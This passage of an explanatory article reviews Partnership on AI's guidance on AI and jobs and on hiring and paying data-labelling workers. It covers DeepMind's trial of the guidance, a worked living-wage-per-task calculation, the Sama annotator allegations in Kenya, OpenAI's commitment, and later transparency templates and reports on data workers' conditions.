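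Another objection is that governments should let AI replace workers and share the gains, perhaps through a universal basic income. PAI replied in the Agenda that governments are far more likely to redistribute money within countries than between them. Workers in poorer countries could therefore lose their jobs to AI developed abroad and get nothing in return. PAI left redistribution out of the Guidelines but accepted that it might be an important part of the solution, especially in the longer term. PAI's case for protecting jobs is strongest while most people depend on wages, and would weaken if AI could eventually do most work.

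PAI's own warning about unsupported claims also applies to companies that endorse the Guidelines, because they can say that their products help workers without publishing any figures on jobs or pay.

### Endorsement and use

PAI reported 13 endorsements of the Guidelines in its 2023 annual report, *Meeting the Moment*, and quoted two endorsers. United for Respect, a US workers' organisation, said the Guidelines reflected "the field's current best thinking" on whether a use of AI spreads prosperity or concentrates wealth. Lama Nachman of Intel called them "a helpful resource" for developing AI that complements workers. Neither quotation mentions a product or policy that had changed because of the Guidelines. Nachman and two people from United for Respect had served on the project's steering committee, and Nachman was also on PAI's board.

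The one change of practice in the 2023 report, OpenAI's commitment on data workers, concerned a separate set of guidelines.

The programme's earlier publications reached people outside PAI. Aspen Digital (2023), part of a US think tank, cited Bell's study in a draft guide to AI in frontline work. Bell summarised and updated the study for the Korea Labor Institute in *AI와 일자리의 질*. Klinova and Bell reported that OpenAI had cited the Agenda in its plan for studying the economic effects of AI that writes code. That is weaker evidence of outside influence, because OpenAI staff had sat on the committee and helped draft the Agenda.

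Evidence that organisations used the Guidelines is harder to find. In March 2026, the web page for Partnership on AI's *AI and Shared Prosperity Initiative* still presented them as a tool for improving workers' economic prospects, but did not name any organisation that had carried out a job impact assessment.

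## Guidance on hiring and paying data workers

AI companies often buy data enrichment, such as image labelling or content moderation, from outside contractors or through crowdsourcing platforms, where anyone who signs up can do small tasks for a fee. Companies went further in adopting PAI's advice on data workers than its Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity. In 2022 DeepMind tested the advice on its own projects and then adopted it across the company.

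### The 2021 white paper

Partnership on AI (PAI) interviewed clients and suppliers throughout 2020 and held a five-week series of online workshops that autumn. More than 30 people took part, from AI companies, labelling firms, civil society and labour organisations. According to PAI's *Developing Guidance for Responsible Data Enrichment Sourcing*, participants concluded that data scientists, engineers and product managers at AI companies could do the most to improve working conditions. These employees write the instructions, choose the suppliers, and accept or reject the finished work.

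Partnership on AI's *Responsible Sourcing of Data Enrichment Services* (2021) explains how clients' decisions affect workers. If a client writes vague instructions, workers may misunderstand the task and have their answers rejected. On many platforms they then lose their pay for that work, and their ratings fall, which makes it harder to get more work. Platforms where workers bid for tasks also drive prices down, since people in rich and poor countries compete for the same jobs. Workers may spend unpaid time looking for tasks, and often pay for their own equipment.

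Partnership on AI gave clients nine questions to ask when choosing a supplier, including what support workers would get if they had to look at graphic material. It also gave advice on each later step, from testing a task to ending a project. It planned to make these recommendations part of the shared prosperity targets, which it never published.

The white paper names 14 workshop participants. They include executives of several labelling firms, a policy employee from OpenAI and a manager from Sama, a labelling company with workers in Kenya. PAI did not list any of the 14 as a data worker.

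### DeepMind's trial

PAI then needed a company to show that the advice was practical. *Implementing Responsible Data Enrichment Practices at an AI Developer* (Jindal, 2022) describes how DeepMind tried it. Sonam Jindal led the project at PAI, which published her case study on 16 November 2022. The case study is the best record of PAI's work on data enrichment that year, since PAI posted no text on the subject with its 2022 annual report.

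DeepMind already had an ethics committee, with an outside chair, for research on human behaviour. The committee followed the rules that universities use for experiments on people, which say that participants must be free to leave a study and that their payment cannot depend on completing a task successfully. But clients pay data workers for the tasks they perform, so DeepMind's reviewers struggled to assess labelling projects, and each research team had to work out for itself how to treat the people it hired.

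PAI and DeepMind's Responsible Development and Innovation team planned to produce a short summary of the white paper and a new review process. They showed drafts to researchers, engineers, programme managers, lawyers, and security and privacy experts, who asked for more practical help. Researchers kept asking what made instructions "good", for example, so the project team wrote a checklist. It also added a table comparing suppliers and a spreadsheet of living wages.

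Two research teams tested the materials. The project team interviewed and surveyed both teams after they passed the new review but before labelling began, and again when their projects were under way or finished. DeepMind then put all the materials on an internal website and announced the new process to the whole company.

### The five guidelines

Partnership on AI's *Data Enrichment Sourcing Guidelines* is the public version of the two-page summary. PAI asks AI developers to do five things:

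1. Pay every worker at least the living wage for their location. Developers should pay for all completed work except in cases of obvious abuse or fraud.
2. Run a pilot, which is a small version of the project, before launching it. The pilot shows how long tasks take and whether workers understand the instructions.
3. Choose workers whose skills or background suit the task, without setting conditions that have nothing to do with it.
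4. Give workers instructions that a representative group has already tried out in the pilot. These should usually include examples of correct and incorrect answers.
5. Communicate regularly. Workers should know how to ask questions, report problems and contest a rejection, and developers should collect their feedback.

The pay rule is firmer than the one in the white paper, which advised clients to make sure that suppliers' contracts guaranteed a living wage "or at least the local minimum wage". A living wage covers a person's basic costs, while a minimum wage is the lowest pay the law allows. PAI tightened its wording on pay between 2021 and 2022, but softened its synthetic media rules and dropped its targets on jobs.

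Partnership on AI also published the checklist in a free online library, along with blank templates for the supplier table and the wage spreadsheet. With these templates, developers don't have to look up the living wage in Nairobi or Manila for each new project.

### Turning a living wage into a price per task

Many platforms pay by the task, so a developer has to convert an hourly wage into a price per task. PAI's method divides the hourly living wage by the number of tasks a worker can complete in an hour, after allowing for time spent on instructions, training and checking.

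Suppose the living wage is $3.00 an hour and a task takes three minutes. A developer who counts only the time spent on tasks will expect 20 tasks an hour and pay $0.15 for each. But if a worker first spends 30 minutes reading instructions and then does 40 tasks, the job takes two and a half hours and pays $6.00, or $2.40 an hour. The worker has completed 16 tasks an hour, so the right price per task is $3.00 divided by 16, or $0.1875.

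That price is still only right for a worker who takes the expected time, does all 40 tasks and gets paid for them:

| Situation | Time | Pay | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks at $0.15 | 2 h 30 min | $6.00 | $2.40 |
| 40 tasks at $0.1875 | 2 h 30 min | $7.50 | $3.00 |
| Same price, but the worker takes four minutes a task | 3 h 10 min | $7.50 | $2.37 |
| Same price, but the client rejects four tasks and does not pay for them | 2 h 30 min | $6.75 | $2.70 |
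| Same price, but only 10 tasks are available | 1 h | $1.88 | $1.88 |

PAI anticipated the problem of slower workers. Its library discourages developers from simply using the median completion time from the pilot, because half the workers could then earn too little. It also asks developers to keep tracking completion times and adjust pay during the project. The rule on paying for completed work deals with most rejections. A developer could solve the last problem by paying $1.50 for reading the instructions and $0.15 for each task, since the instructions take the same time to read however many tasks follow.

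### What changed at DeepMind, and what proved difficult

DeepMind began requiring the same application form for every project involving human data. Staff sent behavioural research projects to the existing committee, while representatives of five teams reviewed data enrichment projects against the new guidelines. Research teams with a strong justification could ask for exceptions to most guidelines, but DeepMind allowed no exceptions to paying a living wage or giving workers a way to contact researchers. It also banned mass rejections of work without a reason and decided to use suppliers only in places where workers would receive cash rather than vouchers.

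Some researchers worried that this would take time and money. DeepMind's managers concluded that clear rules would save researchers' time and reduce long-term costs by producing better data. This is plausible because a team that tests its instructions first is less likely to repeat a project, but Jindal gave no figures for costs, time or data quality.

The project team also revised the checklist, which at first required researchers to include every item, such as examples of common mistakes. Some projects aimed to capture people's instincts and had no wrong answers, so examples could have distorted their results. The team split the list into items that researchers should always include and items that depended on the task.

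Limits on some platforms made the living wage rule hard to apply, and DeepMind could not solve this alone. Some platforms revealed only a worker's country, though living costs can vary widely within a country. Platforms also did not always make it easy to set different rates for different places within one project. DeepMind told researchers to use the most precise location they had, and the national average if they knew only the country. If the living wage is $4.00 in the capital and the national average is $3.00, a worker in the capital could earn 25% less than the living wage, even though the rule is meant to have no exceptions. Using the highest local figure would avoid this but cost more.

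Communication was difficult for similar reasons. PAI wanted researchers to stay in touch with workers and rehire them, but some platforms had few tools for this, and privacy restrictions made it harder. DeepMind planned to invest in better tools, and Jindal suggested using managed suppliers, which recruit and supervise their own workers, for projects that needed closer contact.

### Whether workers benefited

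The case study is good evidence that a large AI company can adopt PAI's procedures. Researchers liked having a single place to go for guidance, and one said, "Everything you have on the microsite is exactly what we needed." But Jindal did not report how many data workers worked on DeepMind's projects, what they earned before and after the change, or whether they noticed any difference. The interviews and surveys she described were with DeepMind's staff.

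Jindal acknowledged that it was difficult to assess the effect on workers so soon, and that the trial was meant to test whether the recommendations were feasible. She also wrote that PAI was "not positioned to audit AI practitioners". Paterson and Hawkins (2022), who worked on the project at DeepMind, were less cautious. In *Best practices for data enrichment*, posted the same day, they wrote that the new process had "enhanced the experience of the people involved in data enrichment tasks", but gave no evidence for this.

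Both accounts come from organisations with an interest in the project's success. DeepMind had a seat on PAI's board, and PAI depended partly on company contributions. This makes evidence from the workers more valuable, and Bell's study had shown that PAI knew how to collect it. Still, Jindal described the procedures and their problems in detail, and the organisations' interest is no reason to doubt that DeepMind introduced them.

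Partnership on AI (PAI) said in *PAI and DeepMind Collaborate to Develop Tools for Sourcing Enriched Data Responsibly* that it planned to use workers' feedback to improve the guidelines. A useful follow-up would have compared workers' hourly earnings, rejected tasks and unanswered questions before and after the change. When PAI recounted the programme's history in 2024, it mentioned no such results and cited the DeepMind trial as showing that the recommendations were "practical and feasible".

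As Jindal pointed out, DeepMind was used to reviewing research on people, so a parallel process for data workers may have taken less effort there than it would at a more commercial company.

### The Kenyan workers at Sama

News reports in January 2023, two months after the case study, gave a much worse picture of the industry. They concerned 51 Sama employees in Nairobi who worked as subcontracted annotators on ChatGPT from 2021 to 2022. Wikipedia's *OpenAI and unions* summarises the annotators' allegations that their tasks included reviewing graphic and violent material for less than $2 an hour, that the work had caused lasting psychological harm, and that they had not known enough about the nature of the tasks. In May 2023, 150 workers who had done subcontracted work on ChatGPT, TikTok and Meta formed a union for African content moderators.

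Sama had presented itself as an ethical employer. The Next Web (2019) reported that the company, then called Samasource, guaranteed a living wage and relied on international advocacy groups to calculate it for each location. Less than $2 an hour is not necessarily below a living wage in Nairobi, because a living wage depends on local costs and how one calculates them. But even a living wage would not have resolved the workers' other complaints.

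People from OpenAI and Sama took part in PAI's 2020 workshops, before the Nairobi project began, and both organisations were on PAI's list of Partners in 2023. In its June 2021 white paper, PAI advised clients to tell workers the purpose of a task where possible, and to ask suppliers how they supported people who saw graphic content. The allegations concern much the same two issues. They do not show that OpenAI broke a promise to PAI, because the five guidelines did not yet exist and neither joining PAI nor attending a workshop committed a company to following the white paper.

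The case also shows a gap in the five guidelines, none of which mentions disturbing content, even though the white paper had raised it. A company could pay a living wage, test its instructions and answer every question, and still leave workers to cope alone with descriptions of violence.

### OpenAI's commitment

Partnership on AI reported in its 2023 annual report that OpenAI had since committed to the guidelines for its work on GPT-4 and later versions. PAI described the commitment as a way to ensure that data workers have conditions that "respect and value their contributions", and did not mention the reports from Kenya.

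The commitment matters because OpenAI was one of the most prominent buyers of data work and critics could now hold it to a specific standard. But PAI did not say what OpenAI had changed, which suppliers the commitment covered, or how anyone would check that workers received a living wage. PAI's account of DeepMind was much more informative because it described the company's review process and the problems staff had run into.

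### From guidelines to public reporting

PAI had meanwhile asked other AI developers why they were not adopting the guidelines. PAI's *Protecting AI’s Essential Workers* describes a workshop that PAI held with them in June 2023. They concluded that developers needed to work more closely with their suppliers, that adoption would not spread without more transparency, and that companies had to act together. Otherwise, competition on cost could produce a "race to the bottom". The companies' employees kept meeting regularly after the workshop.

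On 30 July 2024, PAI proposed five steps for companies: adopt the guidelines, build them into internal reviews, apply them along the supply chain, publish reports on their practices, and give workers a say in future standards. DeepMind's trial had mainly covered the first two steps.

On 28 August, PAI released two draft tools for the next steps in a second post titled *Protecting AI's Essential Workers*. One was guidance on what to ask suppliers about their workers when vetting a supplier, negotiating a contract, monitoring a project and reviewing it afterwards. PAI did not specify what a good answer would be or what evidence a supplier should provide. In *Public Comment*, its feedback form for the drafts, PAI explained that working arrangements varied a lot and that it was wary of "setting an arbitrary ceiling". This is reasonable for some questions, but PAI already had a clear standard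 for pay. It could have asked suppliers for payroll records and compared them with the local living wage.

The other tool, Partnership on AI's *Transparency Template*, has two sets of questions. Each development team answers the first set for a central office in its own company. These questions follow the five guidelines and cover how the team set pay, whether that pay is at least a living wage, and whether it includes time spent on training and instructions.

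The second set is for public reporting by the company as a whole. PAI asks what share of the workers are employees, contractors, or people hired through suppliers or platforms, and where they live. It also asks how the company supports people who see traumatic material, a question that fills the gap in the guidelines. Finally, it asks companies to describe any other harms they found and what they did about them.

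The public questions on pay are weaker than the internal ones. A company has to describe its pay policy and how it ensures teams follow it, but PAI does not ask for actual wages or the number of workers below a living wage. A company could therefore answer every public question in the draft without revealing what anyone earned, which is the information that would matter most to workers' representatives.

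It is unclear whether any company has published a report using the template. Partnership on AI (PAI) marked the 2024 draft "not for distribution", so companies had little reason to use it publicly at first. PAI's annual report for 2024 did not name a company that had done so, and *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) does not mention data enrichment, although it still lists DeepMind, OpenAI and Sama as Partners. PAI announced the final versions of both tools on 29 April 2026 in *Responsible AI Starts with the Data Supply Chain*, again without naming a company that had published a report.

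PAI also sought influence through international standards. In *AI and Human Rights* (May 2025), PAI wrote that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had incorporated PAI's data enrichment guidelines into forthcoming advice for companies. The OECD (2026) has since published that advice, which more than 100 experts from governments, companies, civil society and workers' organisations helped to develop. The advice could reach companies that have never dealt with PAI.

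### Data workers' conditions in 2025 and 2026

Recent evidence suggests that poor conditions remain common. Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates companies on how they treat workers, gave the labelling company Appen 4 points out of 10. Fairwork based the score on a company-wide survey of workers, 14 interviews with workers and evidence from managers. Appen earned its points for complying with local minimum wages, trying to prevent unfair management and promoting a collective voice for workers. Four years earlier, PAI's white paper had cited Appen's code of ethics, which includes a commitment to fair pay, as an example.

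Appen made 15 changes after engaging with Fairwork, an outside assessor, including expanding its mental health support. Fairwork consulted workers and published a score, but PAI did neither at DeepMind.

Data workers in the United States have similar problems, according to Alphabet Workers Union's *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025). The union and its partners surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15. One of those partners, TechEquity, is also a PAI Partner. The union campaigns for these workers, and a survey of this size cannot establish how common each problem is across the industry. But the findings suggest that bad conditions are not limited to work outsourced to poor countries.

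The living wage, the standard at the centre of PAI's guidelines, is still under discussion. WageIndicator Foundation's *AI Runs on Human Labour* (2026) announced a debate, organised with the Data Labelers Association, on the minimum a data worker needs to earn to cover basic needs. The foundation described data workers as often underpaid, with few rights and little psychological support. It presented its method for calculating base pay as open to question by worker representatives. PAI's guidelines tell developers to look up a living wage, so their usefulness depends on the figures developers find.

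PAI now does much of its work on data enrichment by supporting Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a sustainability organisation and PAI Partner. BSR's *Labor Rights in the AI Data Supply Chain* describes a working group that will discuss labour rights, assess human rights across the sector and produce practical tools. Only AI developers can join. That may help companies talk frankly about their suppliers, but it excludes workers, even though PAI's own five-step path calls for including them.
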